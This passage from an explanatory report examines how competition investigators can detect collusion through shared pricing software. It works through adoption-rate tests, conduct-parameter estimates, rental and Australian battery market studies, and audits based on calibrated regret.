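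*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. Many did, but the algorithm did little to raise prices. Some participants repeatedly overrode it and others undercut its prices, both of which discouraged further adoption. The paper suggests that these results may understate the risk, since firms would be more willing to adopt an algorithm they believed was collusive and profitable.

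The adoption-rate test is also harder to interpret if firms keep software that produces high prices and drop software that doesn't, because high prices can then cause high adoption. An investigator should therefore look at which clients left and when, as well as which ones joined.

Anyone who repeats the German study with recent data will have to account for new pricing rules that took effect on 1 April 2026. Economists at ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) compared the two weeks before and after that date and found that petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre, nearly twice the effect the 2021 draft reported when both stations adopted software. Smaller chains and independent stations raised their margins more than large chains did, so comparing stations on the same dates wouldn't fully separate the effect of the rules from that of the software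 if small and large chains also adopt software at different rates.

### False positives

Even a well-measured price increase can have causes other than an agreement. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple algorithms that respond to rivals' prices can raise prices when firms are competing. Learning agents can also reach high prices without an agreement, as the German stations may have done. Harrington, in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, says that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' knowledge. His model with Ortner rules this out only for a flat fee, so if the fee is based on revenue, prices might rise with adoption without any agreement among the clients.

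Adopters' average price can also rise with adoption without any coordination, if the software corrects a common pricing mistake. Suppose hotels without the software undercharge, at $30 a night, while hotels with it compete and each set the best price for themselves. When almost no hotels have the software, an adopter charges $32.50 on average because its rivals' prices are low. When all hotels have it, they charge $33.30.

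The increase is only 80 cents, compared with nearly $17 for a cartel. An investigator should therefore test whether β is as large as an agreement would produce, not just whether it is above zero. This comparison requires an estimate of how readily customers switch between sellers.

### False negatives

The test can also miss an agreement. Suppose every hotel in a town agrees on the first day to charge cartel prices, and the vendor then takes two years to connect them all. Throughout, the hotels still waiting charge $50, and the connected hotels charge $50 on average. Prices are far above the competitive benchmark, but β is zero because they don't change as adoption rises. Harrington calls this a special case and expects the test to work as long as the agreement grows along with adoption. The case may not be so rare if the vendor signs up the main competitors together before it begins. Prices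 would jump suddenly when the agreement started, so the investigator should request records from well before the first installation.

A vendor that knows about the test could also set prices that pass it. Harrington argues that this would mean giving up enough profit that the test would still be useful, but in the hotel example the loss is bearable. If the cartel held its average price at $39 as adoption grew from half the market to all of it, the test would find no increase over that period. With full adoption, the hotels would still earn about 57% of the extra profit they could make by charging $50 instead of the competitive price.

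If every competitor already uses the software, adoption no longer varies within the market. The investigator can instead compare that market with similar ones where adoption is lower, or use prices from the years when firms were still joining. The investigator can also look at rents after some landlords cancel their subscriptions because of a lawsuit. If there was an agreement, rents should fall in the buildings that remain on the system. But the lawsuit may also make the remaining landlords more cautious, so the best comparison is between cities that faced the same lawsuit but lost different shares of their subscribers.

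## Testing whether firms act as if they cared about rivals' profits

The adoption-rate test needs little more than prices and dates, but it can't show whose profit a price serves. An investigator who also has sales data can run a conduct test. Suppose a firm, or the software that prices for it, maximises

Own profit + λ × profit of rivals that use the same vendor

Economists call the weight λ the conduct parameter. At λ = 0, the firm ignores its rivals' profits, as it would under competition. At λ = 1, it values a dollar of their profit as much as a dollar of its own, and the group prices like a cartel. The investigator looks for the λ that best fits what the firms did.

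### A price cut that pays at λ = 0 but not at λ = 1

Suppose the two hotels from the earlier examples share a vendor and each charge $50. Each has no costs and sells 100 − 2p + P rooms, where p is its own price and P is the other hotel's. One considers cutting its price to $45 while the other stays at $50.

| | Profit if both charge $50 | Profit after the cut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel that cuts its price | 2,500 | 2,700 | +200 |
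| Its rival | 2,500 | 2,250 | −250 |

At λ = 0 the cut is worth 200, so the hotel should make it. At λ = 1 it is worth 200 − 250 = −50, so the hotel should leave its price alone. The hotel's gain equals the weighted loss to its rival at λ = 0.8, so a hotel that could have made this cut and didn't is behaving as if λ were at least 0.8. If it also passes up a cut of only $1, which would gain it 48 and cost its rival 50, the minimum rises to 0.96.

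This reasoning depends on knowing the hotel's costs. If each occupied room cost $25 to service, $50 would be the competitive price, and cutting it to $45 would reduce the hotel's profit by $50. A price of $50 is therefore consistent with both a cartel that pays nothing to service a room and competitors that pay $25 per occupied room.

An investigator who can't observe costs can compare markets with similar firms to markets with less similar ones. Suppose the hotels in a second town are less alike, so half as many guests switch to the other hotel when one raises its price, and both charge $33.30. If each hotel maximises its own profit, providing a room must cost $25 in the first town and about $8 in the second. If the hotels in each town maximise their joint profit, it must cost nothing in either town. There is no obvious reason for a hotel's costs to depend on how similar its competitor is,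 so joint profit maximisation is the better explanation.

### Which apartments used the software

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) applies this idea to US apartments, using yearly rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas. By 2019, the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million units, including about 80% of the units in those areas' larger buildings.

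Calder-Wang and Kim found out which management companies had bought which product, and when, so they did not have to infer adoption from prices, as researchers had done for German petrol stations. They used archived lists of users from an industry conference, press releases in which vendors announced new customers, and the companies' social media. By 2019, 25% of the buildings and 34% of the units were using pricing software, and all 20 of the largest management companies had adopted it. Their count of 2.42 million units is close to the 2.55 million that RealPage's disclosures imply for the same cities.

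Calder-Wang and Kim knew each building's manager only as of 2019, so a building that Greystar took over in 2017 would count as an adopter from 2010, when Greystar bought the software. They argue that such mistakes make any effect harder to find. The rents are also asking rents rather than signed ones, and because they are yearly, they can't show how landlords reacted to one another from week to week.

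### Rents in the slump and the recovery

Calder-Wang and Kim compared adopters with buildings in the same city and rent range that never adopted the software. These are their preferred estimates for four years:

| Year | Adopters' rents compared with non-adopters' | Adopters' occupancy compared with non-adopters' |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7% lower | 0.4 points higher |
| 2013 | 1.3% higher | 0.5 points lower |
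| 2015 | 2.7% higher | 0.7 points lower |
| 2018 | 2.0% higher | 0.5 points lower |

Adopters charged less in 2009, which coordination can't explain. A better explanation is that managers without the software were slow to notice the recession and kept asking for the previous year's rent. Faster price cuts are an efficiency gain because they fill apartments that would otherwise stand empty. Calder-Wang and Kim's *Coordinated vs Efficient Prices* (2023), the study's first draft, already reported this finding.

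The evidence on rents is stronger than the evidence on occupancy. The 0.4-point increase in occupancy in 2009 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by 2010 adopters' occupancy was slightly lower than non-adopters'. To check that local conditions weren't driving adoption, Calder-Wang and Kim also predicted each building's adoption from how common the software was in the other cities where its manager operated. Using this method, they estimated that adopters' rents were 16% lower in 2009, with no gain in occupancy. That gap seems too large to be caused by the software alone.

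In the recovery, faster reactions and coordination would both raise adopters' rents, so comparing adopters with non-adopters can't separate the two. Calder-Wang and Kim therefore used a version of the adoption-rate test, comparing adopters across neighbourhoods. As the share of a neighbourhood's units using the same product rises from zero to 100%, YieldStar users' rents rise by about 4% and their occupancy falls by 4 percentage points. For LRO users, rents rise by about 7% and occupancy falls by 5.6 percentage points. The share using the other product has no clear effect.

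The fall in occupancy helps rule out stronger demand, which should raise both rents and occupancy. Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that rising costs could produce the same pattern. New construction might too. If developers put up expensive buildings in a neighbourhood that is becoming fashionable and their managers use the software, adoption and rents could rise while the new apartments leave more units empty.

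### Own profit or joint profit

Calder-Wang and Kim ran the conduct test on ten cities, including Atlanta, Dallas, Los Angeles and Seattle. They first estimated how renters choose between apartments, using data on income, household size and age. On average, a building that raises its rent by 1% loses about 3.3% of its tenants. Of those who leave, 79% move to rentals outside the data, such as houses and small buildings.

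These estimates give the markup each building would charge at any λ. Subtracting that markup from the rent gives the landlord's implied cost. As in the two-town example, the better λ is the one whose implied costs are less related to how closely competing buildings resemble one another, here in age, number of bedrooms and quality.

From 2009 to 2017, a model in which YieldStar users maximized their joint profit fitted the data better than one in which each firm maximized its own. The same was true among LRO users. The test statistic was at least 2.2 for each product, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Between users of different products it was only about 0.5, too low to distinguish coordination from competition. After RealPage bought LRO, the statistic for full coordination among all its clients was 1.5, which was also inconclusive, but models in which clients gave rivals' profits a weight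 of up to 0.8 still fitted better than a model with zero weight.

The test shows which of two explanations fits better, even if both fit poorly. In the earlier period, even λ = 0.1 fit better than λ = 0, so the result is good evidence against purely independent pricing but doesn't show that λ was exactly 1.

Shared ownership doesn't seem to be the cause. In Seattle, the standard concentration index, which is the sum of firms' squared percentage shares, is 61 for building owners, 287 for management companies and about 2,800 for pricing software. US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. When Calder-Wang and Kim treated all the buildings under one manager as having a single owner, the assumption that firms maximize joint profit still fitted the data for 2009 to 2017 better.

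LRO's users look at least as coordinated as YieldStar's in the neighbourhood comparison, which is puzzling because LRO, according to its developer, relied on public data. If that is true, either joint-profit pricing doesn't require pooled nonpublic data, or the tests are detecting something else that users of the same product have in common. Either possibility weakens the link between these results and the government's complaint, which focuses on YieldStar and its successor.

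### How much renters paid

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that joint-profit pricing added $25 a month to the average adopter's rent in 2019, up from $14 in 2009. The $25 is 1.4% of an average rent of about $1,800. In a quarter of local markets, the added rent was more than $37 a month. Across the 4.2 million US units that they think use the software, the $25 adds up to about $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper's yearly figure of $1.5 billion doesn't match its monthly one.

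In slides for a Federal Trade Commission conference six days later, Calder-Wang and Kim gave the markup as $53. That figure assumes that RealPage coordinated all its clients after buying LRO, but the test for full coordination was inconclusive in that case. The $25 estimate has better support but may be too low, because it holds other landlords' rents fixed, and those landlords would probably charge more once adopters did.

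The software's overall effect on rents also depends on the efficiency gain. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-adopters' markups were 49% above the most profitable level from 2009 to 2011 and 29% below it from 2016 to 2019. In Seattle in 2009, few buildings used the software, and its faster response to the recession lowered adopters' rents by more than coordination raised them. By 2019, both effects raised rents, though only the coordination effect is a departure from the competitive benchmark.

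### The White House estimate and the replies

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers published a much larger figure in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*. The Council tried to isolate the cost of coordination, excluding any gain from better forecasting. NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by a housing advocacy group, reports a cost of $70 a month for each unit in a building that used the software, and more than $3.8 billion in total in 2023.

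The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief The Anticompetitive Costs of Algorithmic Pricing* (2024) bases the White House figure on Calder-Wang and Kim's 2024 draft, so the figure isn't independent evidence. In that draft, a building that raised its rent by 1% lost 4.79% of its tenants if it acted alone and 1.93% if every building did the same. The Council assumed that RealPage's clients faced a loss somewhere between the two, depending on how much of the local market used the software. If a quarter of units used it, the loss would be about 4.1%, and the textbook formula for a profit-maximising markup would then put rents about 5% above the competitive level. This method produces an estimated overcharge wherever anyone uses the software, whether or not landlords coordinate.

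The White House estimate also relies heavily on the estimated share of tenants lost when every building raises its rent by 1%. That figure is now 1.3% in the 2026 version, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. If a single building that raises its rent by 1% loses 3.3% of its tenants, and 79% of them leave the surveyed buildings altogether, then a 1% increase everywhere should lose about 2.6%. Averages over very different buildings needn't multiply exactly, but this is a large gap. The conduct test uses the estimated switching between individual buildings instead of this summary figure, so the problem mainly affects the White House estimate.

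RealPage says its software uses rents from elsewhere to estimate how sensitive renters are to price. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that such an estimate could lead to either competitive or joint-profit prices. The price would be competitive if the software estimates how many tenants a building loses when it alone raises its rent, and joint-profit if the software estimates how many the building loses when all of RealPage's clients raise their rents.

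According to an article published by PYMNTS, the markup Calder-Wang and Kim found is small because coordination becomes less valuable as buildings fill up, as Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol found. An empty unit also has some value, according to the article, because the landlord may be able to rent it for more later.

This is a good reason to doubt estimates as large as $70. It can also explain why an independent landlord would leave some units empty. But the value of waiting shouldn't depend on how many neighbours use the same product, so it doesn't by itself explain why rents rise and occupancy falls as neighbours adopt it. Calder-Wang and Kim partly allow for capacity by letting costs rise as a building fills up. They leave out the value of waiting, arguing that a few days' vacancy matters little when a lease lasts a year or more.

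### Recomputing the Australian electricity market

Electricity markets publish much more data on sellers' behavior. Eschenbaum's study covers large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market, which charge at midday, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers in each region until it has met demand, and pays every accepted seller the price of the last offer accepted. A battery's owner offers power in ten price bands. The owner sets the prices the day before but can move power between bands until shortly before each five-minute interval.

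Owners commonly leave this to bidding software. Eschenbaum used company filings, owners' statements and knowledge of which equipment comes with which software to link 42 of 52 batteries to a provider. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic ran about two-thirds of those batteries' capacity. The study covers April 2025 to February 2026 and has no record of any battery changing provider in that period.

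The conduct test doesn't need a model of customers' choices, because demand for electricity hardly changes within five minutes. It works like this:

1. Estimate what a battery's stored energy would be worth later, since power sold at six o'clock isn't available at seven.
2. Find an evening interval in which the battery offered power just above the market price, and move 10%, 25% or 50% of it down to a price that the operator was accepting.
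3. Recompute the whole market with a copy of the operator's program. Without any changes to the bids, the copy typically reproduces the real price to within five cents per megawatt-hour.
4. Record the change in profit for the battery's owner, and for other owners whose batteries use the same software.
5. Repeat this for 15,882 combinations of battery and interval, and find the λ that leaves the fewest profitable changes unexplained, giving more weight to large ones.

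Selling more power often earns the owner more, but it lowers the price every other seller receives. At λ = 0, an owner ignores rivals' profits and should take any such gain. The table shows the best-fitting λ for each range of the provider's share, and how much of the unexplained profit disappears when λ moves from zero to that value. The share is measured only among batteries offering capacity near the market price, so it excludes gas and hydro plants.

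| Provider's share | Tesla: best λ | Tesla: improvement in fit | Fluence: best λ | Fluence: improvement in fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 1.00 | 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| 30–40% | 1.00 | 25.2% | 0.74 | 6.5% |
| 40–50% | 1.00 | 27.8% | 1.00 | 18.0% |
| 50–60% | 1.00 | 13.8% | 1.00 | 12.0% |
| 60–70% | 1.00 | 20.1% | 1.00 | 10.6% |

Below a 30% share, λ = 1 fits only slightly better than λ = 0, so the estimate provides little evidence. The improvement in fit increases sharply once the share passes about 30%, which Eschenbaum interprets as a threshold for coordination. Above 70%, a single owner usually holds most of the provider's capacity, leaving too few cases to test.

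When a battery held back, 83% of the effect on other batteries that the software seemed to take into account fell on batteries with a different owner. A merger authority that looked only at ownership would count these firms as independent competitors.

Even at the best λ, at least 72% of the unexplained profit remains. Something else accounts for most of the apparent mistakes in the bids, so a λ near 1 doesn't fully describe how the software behaves.

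### Checking the battery result

Any batteries selling at the same time lose money when the price falls, so a test might find λ = 1 for a group with nothing else in common. Eschenbaum therefore formed 500 placebo groups of batteries with different owners and software, matched to the real group by number and capacity. None improved the fit as much as the batteries that shared a provider, but for Tesla the placebo groups still improved it by 13% on average, compared with 20% for the real group. For Fluence, the placebo groups improved it by 2% on average and the real group by 10%. About two-thirds of Tesla's improvement may therefore have nothing to do with sharing software.

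The test values each change at prices the bidder didn't yet know, so hindsight could also be producing the result. If it were, the result should be strongest for bids made long in advance. Instead, the result is strongest for bids made in the last 15 minutes, when forecasts are most accurate, and disappears for bids made more than an hour ahead.

Owners might also hold back because of costs that the study leaves out, such as wear or warranty limits. These costs would have to be between A$8 and A$59 per megawatt-hour to explain the result, and in two of Tesla's four ranges no fixed cost could explain it. Eschenbaum considers most of these costs too high because numerical choices in the estimates could account for only about A$11. But that figure measures calculation error, not the cost of wear, so a missing cost seems possible for Fluence, where A$8 to A$28 would be enough. The check also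 assumes that the missing cost is the same in every interval, so it doesn't rule out a forecasting error that grows when power is scarce. All the batteries on one provider's software might share such an error.

Eschenbaum estimates that the restraint raised the regional price by A$1.28 per megawatt-hour in the typical affected interval, about 1% of the price, and cost consumers about A$5.5 million a year. The estimate includes only one battery's change at a time, so full coordination could cost consumers more. The cost should also grow as companies build more batteries.

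The batteries gained very little by comparison. When holding back hurt the owner but helped the group as a whole, owners gave up about A$34,000 a year and other batteries on the same software gained about A$65,000. This count is deliberately narrow, but it makes a secret scheme look less likely because there would be so little money to share.

### A public-data reform that aligned bids

On 1 July 2025, the Australian market operator began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held, along with the previous day's level for each battery. Eschenbaum measured how closely pairs of batteries moved together before and after the change, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (perfect alignment).

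| Pair of batteries | Price level of offers, before | After | Timing of changes to bids, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Same provider, different region | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Different provider, same region | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The clearest change was that pairs of batteries with the same provider became more likely to change their bids in the same intervals, especially if they were in the same region. The price levels of their offers stayed about as similar as before while those of other pairs drifted apart, so they became more alike only in relative terms.

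Common software can raise competitors' offers together without putting any weight on rivals' profits. When published figures show that a region is running short of stored energy, one provider's algorithm responds in the same way for every client and raises all their offers. After the reform, batteries' offers were indeed higher when energy was scarce and lower when it was plentiful. The share of sampled cases in which a different energy bid would have earned the owner at least A$1 more also fell, from 22% to 9%.

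The same information therefore made the batteries more efficient and the bids of competitors that shared a provider more closely aligned. All of that information was public, so a rule that only stops a vendor from pooling private data wouldn't have prevented the alignment.

### Why a high λ doesn't prove an agreement

A conduct test shows which objective firms' choices resemble, but those choices can look as if the firms cared about rivals' profits even without an agreement. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to RealPage's code, list some possible explanations. The vendor might have written joint profit into the algorithm, or the software might have reached similar prices by mistake, either because it ignored competitors' prices, as in Baek and colleagues' simulations, or because it ran price experiments at competing buildings on the same days. In their slides, Calder-Wang and Kim describe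 their results as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

A vendor interested only in its own fees can also produce a positive λ. In Harrington and Ortner's hotel example, a conduct test on busy nights alone would give λ = 0.23, even though the average price over all nights is competitive. Eschenbaum tests only evenings, when prices are highest, so this could explain some of the battery result, but probably not all of it, because the battery estimates are much closer to 1.

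Calder-Wang and Kim's test assumes that an adopter pricing for itself knows the demand it faces, so if pooled information changes independent prices, the effect could be mistaken for a change in λ. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues propose a way around this in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026), a preliminary draft. They calculate every cost level at which independent landlords could have charged the observed rents, whatever each landlord knew about the market. If none of those costs is believable, better information can't explain the rents, which must have depended on landlords expecting punishment for undercutting.

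λ also doesn't show who was responsible for a price. It describes the final price, which at RealPage combined a recommendation with a manager's decision to accept or change it. Battery owners choose settings such as how much risk to take, and Eschenbaum assumes that they rarely override the resulting bids but has no data on how often they do. A low λ wouldn't rule out an agreement either, since competitors can agree to fix prices and then cheat. A court needs evidence of what the firms communicated or accepted, which prices alone can't provide.

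Calder-Wang and Kim suggest using a positive result to justify a closer investigation. An authority could then demand the vendor's code and check directly whether the algorithm gives any weight to the profits of a client's rivals.

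## Auditing the pricing algorithm

An investigator with access to the vendor's software can run experiments that never occur in the market. Harrington calls this an audit, in which someone repeatedly feeds an algorithm chosen inputs and works out from the outputs how it operates. Private plaintiffs usually can't do this until a court orders the vendor to disclose its software, so they rarely have audit results when they file a lawsuit, though an audit can strengthen their case later.

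How much an auditor can learn depends on what the vendor hands over.

| What the auditor has | What it permits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Clients' prices and sales | Estimating whether a client would have earned more at other prices | Why the software chose those prices |
| Logs of inputs, settings and recommendations | Rebuilding real recommendations step by step | What the software would do in other conditions |
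| A working test copy | Changing one input at a time | Settings used only in the live system, and later versions |
| Source code and design documents | Finding the objective, the inputs and the fixed rules | What a model learned from its data |
| Training data and the means to retrain | Rebuilding the model with fewer clients | Anything clients arranged outside the software |

### Changing the adoption rate inside the algorithm

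Harrington's audit applies the idea behind the adoption-rate test to the software itself. The auditor raises the share of competitors using the algorithm, keeps everything else fixed, and records the price it recommends at each level of demand. If the price rises at a large fraction of those levels, Harrington concludes that the vendor probably designed the algorithm as part of an agreement.

The formulas in Harrington's model of the hotel market show what to expect. If demand is a on a given night and μ on average, and a share θ of hotels use the software, the vendor recommends

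Without an agreement: μ/(2b − d) + (a − μ) / 2(b − dθ)

With an agreement: m + (a − μ) / 2(b − dθ)

Here m, the average price under an agreement, rises from $33.30 to $50 as adoption spreads. The table uses the same numbers as before (b = 2, d = 1, no costs, and demand of 80 or 120).

| Adoption rate | No agreement, weak demand | No agreement, strong demand | Agreement, weak demand | Agreement, strong demand |
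|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $27.60 | $39.00 | $30.00 | $41.50 |
| Half | $26.70 | $40.00 | $32.40 | $45.70 |
| Three quarters | $25.30 | $41.30 | $35.50 | $51.50 |
| All | $23.30 | $43.30 | $40.00 | $60.00 |

Prices on nights with weak demand are the most informative about whether there is an agreement. As adoption rises from 50% to 100%, the weak-demand price falls by about $3.30 without an agreement and rises by about $7.60 with one. The strong-demand price rises in both cases. The gap between the two prices can't reveal an agreement either, because at any given adoption rate it is the same with or without one.

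Counting the levels of demand at which the price rises can mislead. Suppose demand is 105 on four nights out of five and 80 on the fifth, so the average is still 100. As adoption goes from half to all, a vendor without an agreement raises the price by about 80 cents on the four busier nights and cuts it by $3.30 on the quiet one. The price rises on 80% of nights, but the average price doesn't change. An auditor should therefore weight each change by its size and by how often that level of demand occurs.

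This audit avoids the main weakness of the market test, which is that landlords may adopt software because rents are already rising. The auditor sets the level of demand, so rising demand in a city can't distort the result.

However, real software may have no setting for the adoption rate. In the theoretical model, the vendor redesigns its pricing rule as clients join. A real vendor might do this when it retrains its software or when its staff change a rule. Removing half the clients from the finished software's list could then leave every price unchanged, even if the vendor were running a cartel.

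The auditor would need to retrain the model without those clients, or run old versions of the software on today's inputs. Retraining on less data can change prices for reasons unrelated to coordination, so the auditor also needs a comparison. If Denver rents fall when the auditor removes half the Denver clients, but not when the same number are removed from other cities, the fall is unlikely to be due to a shortage of data.

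### Calibrated regret

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs no access to the code. It tests whether a seller's prices were close to the most profitable ones it could have chosen, given what its rivals charged. If they were, the seller was competing, regardless of how its software works.

The measure is calibrated regret. For each price p that the seller charged, the auditor finds the price q that would have earned the most if the seller had charged q every time it charged p. Adding up these gains gives

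Calibrated regret = Σ over p of max over q of the average of [(q − c)·x(q) − (p − c)·x(p)]

Here c is the seller's cost and x(q) is the quantity it would have sold at price q if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. The average is over all pricing rounds, and rounds in which the seller didn't charge p count as zero.

Suppose a hotel in the cartel charges $40 on quiet nights and $60 on busy ones. It could have earned $200 more on each quiet night by charging $30, and $450 more on each busy night by charging $45. If quiet and busy nights are equally common, its calibrated regret is $325 a night, or 12.5% of its profit.

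A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass a test based on this measure. In their example, two sellers have costs of 10 and 20 cents, and competitive prices would be about 50 and 55 cents. Instead, both charge 66 cents, but one can recognise customers who won't pay more than 50 cents for either product and charges them 30 cents. With those extra sales, it earns slightly more than it would from any single price, so its best-in-hindsight regret is not positive. Calibrated regret reveals the problem, because the seller would have earned more by charging 60 cents whenever it charged 66.

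The weaker measure can also fail when no seller has private information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that one seller can steer a common type of learning algorithm into charging high prices while both sellers' best-in-hindsight regret shrinks towards zero. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two standard algorithms of this type settled on competitive prices in million-round simulations, but proves that the weaker standard is compatible with arbitrarily high prices. An auditor should therefore require the calibrated version.

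### When the auditor doesn't know costs

Like the conduct test, the regret audit depends on the seller's costs. When those costs are uncertain, Hartline and colleagues give the seller the benefit of the doubt. The auditor sets a range of plausible costs, calculates regret for each, and uses the lowest result.

The width of that range can determine the outcome. This table gives the lowest regret per night for the hotels, whose true cost is zero.

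| Prices on quiet and busy nights | Auditor knows the cost is zero | Auditor allows up to $10 | Auditor allows up to $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26.70 and $40 (competitors that see demand) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $23.30 and $43.30 (a vendor maximising its fees) | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| $40 and $60 (a cartel) | 325 | 125 | 12.5 |

An auditor who allows costs of up to $25 can't tell the cartel from a vendor whose average price is exactly competitive. Both would fail at a strict threshold of 10 and pass at a threshold of 20.

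Hartline and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated two Q-learning sellers in 2025. The sellers' costs were 10 and 20 cents, and they usually settled on prices of 60 and 65 cents, well above the competitive level. The first seller's estimated regret was about 1.2 cents a round at its true cost of 10 cents, but only 0.3 cents if the auditor assumed a cost of 30 cents. With a threshold of 0.6 cents, an auditor who knew the seller's cost would fail it, but one who considered 30 cents plausible would pass it.

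They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and note that vendors could be required to log the costs that clients enter. Logging seems the better solution for a shared vendor because, if the software needs a cost to calculate a price, the auditor can look it up, although a client might have entered a false one.

### How much data the test needs

Regret depends on what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge, which sales records don't show. In its original form, the test requires the seller to randomly try every possible price from time to time and to record the probability of each. The auditor then uses the rounds in which the seller charged $45, for example, to estimate how much it would have sold at $45 in the other rounds.

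The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable answer is

2 · ln(2k²/α) · (k·p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, α the accepted chance of error, p̄ the highest price, r the target level of regret, and π the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. In the paper's units, the seller sells at most one item per round.

Suppose there are ten possible prices, the seller tries each at least one time in 20, the chance of error is 5%, and the target is 5% of the highest price. The formula then requires about 293 million rounds. A petrol station that changed its price every five minutes would need almost 2,800 years, and half its prices would have to be random. If it tried each price only one time in 200, so that 5% of its prices were random, it would need about 27 billion rounds.

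The formula covers the worst case, so a real test might work with far less data. But the 2025 paper describes the method as best suited to online markets with very frequent sales. It seems unlikely to work for a landlord who rents each apartment once a year.

The 2025 version no longer requires the seller to try every price. For each untried price, the auditor assumes the seller would have sold as much as it did at the next lower price it tried. This is cautious, because customers normally buy less when the price goes up.

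The audit can also make a competitive seller look bad. Suppose a hotel charges the competitive price of $33.30 and sells about 67 rooms. The only other price it has tried is $30, at which it sold 73. The auditor has to assume that the hotel would also sell 73 rooms at $33 and earn about $200 more, when in fact it would sell 67 and earn nothing extra. The seller has to show that its regret is low, and a hotel that rarely changes its prices may be unable to do so.

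### What passing and failing mean

If a seller's regret is below the target and its records are good enough, it will pass the test with high probability. If its regret is more than twice the target even at the most favourable plausible cost, it will probably fail. For regret between those levels, there is no guarantee either way.

A pass means the seller's prices were close to the most profitable response to its rivals, for some plausible cost and given the information its own prices reveal. This is good evidence that the seller did not collude, but little evidence about the market as a whole. If one hotel keeps its price high and another undercuts it in the most profitable way, the second passes even though both may charge more than the competitive price. An auditor therefore needs to test all the vendor's clients in a market.

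A failure is harder to interpret. The software may be bad at pricing. RealPage's governor, which favoured price increases over decreases, could produce regret even if the building had no competitors. The test also doesn't account for how rivals would react to a price cut, so a seller that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation will fail the test, even though US law generally permits such tacit collusion. Hartline and colleagues propose the test partly as a basis for new legal standards. Under today's law, a failure doesn't show that anyone made an agreement.

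### Whether a shared vendor could pass client by client

If no seller has any calibrated regret, their prices form a correlated equilibrium. Hartline explains this with a mediator who chooses all the sellers' prices together and recommends to each seller its own price. In equilibrium, no seller can gain by ignoring the recommendation. A shared pricing vendor closely resembles such a mediator.

All the vendor's clients could therefore pass while their prices moved together. Hartline and colleagues allow this deliberately, because a test that prohibited correlation would also fail competitors that respond to the same changes in demand. Hotels in a business district, for example, all know that demand is higher during the week, so their prices will rise and fall together even if they compete.

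In the hotel example, correlation alone can't raise the average price. A hotel with no costs has no regret only if its price is a quarter of the sum of expected demand and its rivals' expected price. Averaging over all nights gives m = (100 + m)/4, where m is the average price and 100 is average demand, so m is $33.30 whatever the vendor tells its clients.

This result depends on linear demand. Some markets have several sets of prices at which no seller wants to change its own price. A vendor could steer its clients to the set with the highest prices, and every client would still pass the audit.

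A shared vendor could also defeat the test by coordinating its price experiments across sellers. The auditor estimates a seller's sales at other prices by treating rivals' prices as fixed, which only works if each seller's random price changes are unrelated to its rivals'. If a vendor always moves two hotels' prices together, each hotel's records will make customers look less sensitive to price than they are, as in the earlier example of software that ignored competitors' prices. The cartel price of $50 then looks most profitable, and both hotels pass the test even if the auditor knows their costs are zero.

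To prevent this, the auditor should check that the software makes a separate random choice for each client. With all the clients' records, the auditor can also estimate how a hotel's sales depend on both its own prices and its rivals' prices. An audit of a shared vendor could therefore be stronger than the original test, which uses one seller's data at a time.

Passing doesn't mean that the sellers' algorithms have learned nothing useful about one another, either. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that in some markets, learning algorithms that meet the calibrated standard can't avoid producing such information. Their proof uses an algorithm with three options, whose payoffs change halfway through:

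| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Second half | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No single option earns more than zero overall. An algorithm with no calibrated regret must choose option 1 throughout the first half and switch to option 2 for at least half of the rounds in the second, so it earns at least 0.25 a round. It can do this only because its choices have come to reflect the changing payoffs. The full proof replaces these payoffs with another learning algorithm.

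Hartline and colleagues conclude that a ban on all implicit exchange of information between algorithms would also rule out software that competes well. Their examples are extreme cases built for the proof, so they don't show how often this would happen in a real market. The researchers also recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors, common price recommendations and pooled data from competitors, so even they would not treat passing their test as enough to clear a vendor like RealPage.

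### Reading the code

Source code is most useful for finding rules that someone wrote down, and the most important of these is the objective. A program might choose each building's rent to maximise that building's revenue, or choose many rents together to maximise the total. Maximising the total is ordinary if one company owns all the buildings, but if the total includes several owners' buildings, the program is setting rents as a cartel would. The reviewer therefore has to check both the formula and how the software groups properties.

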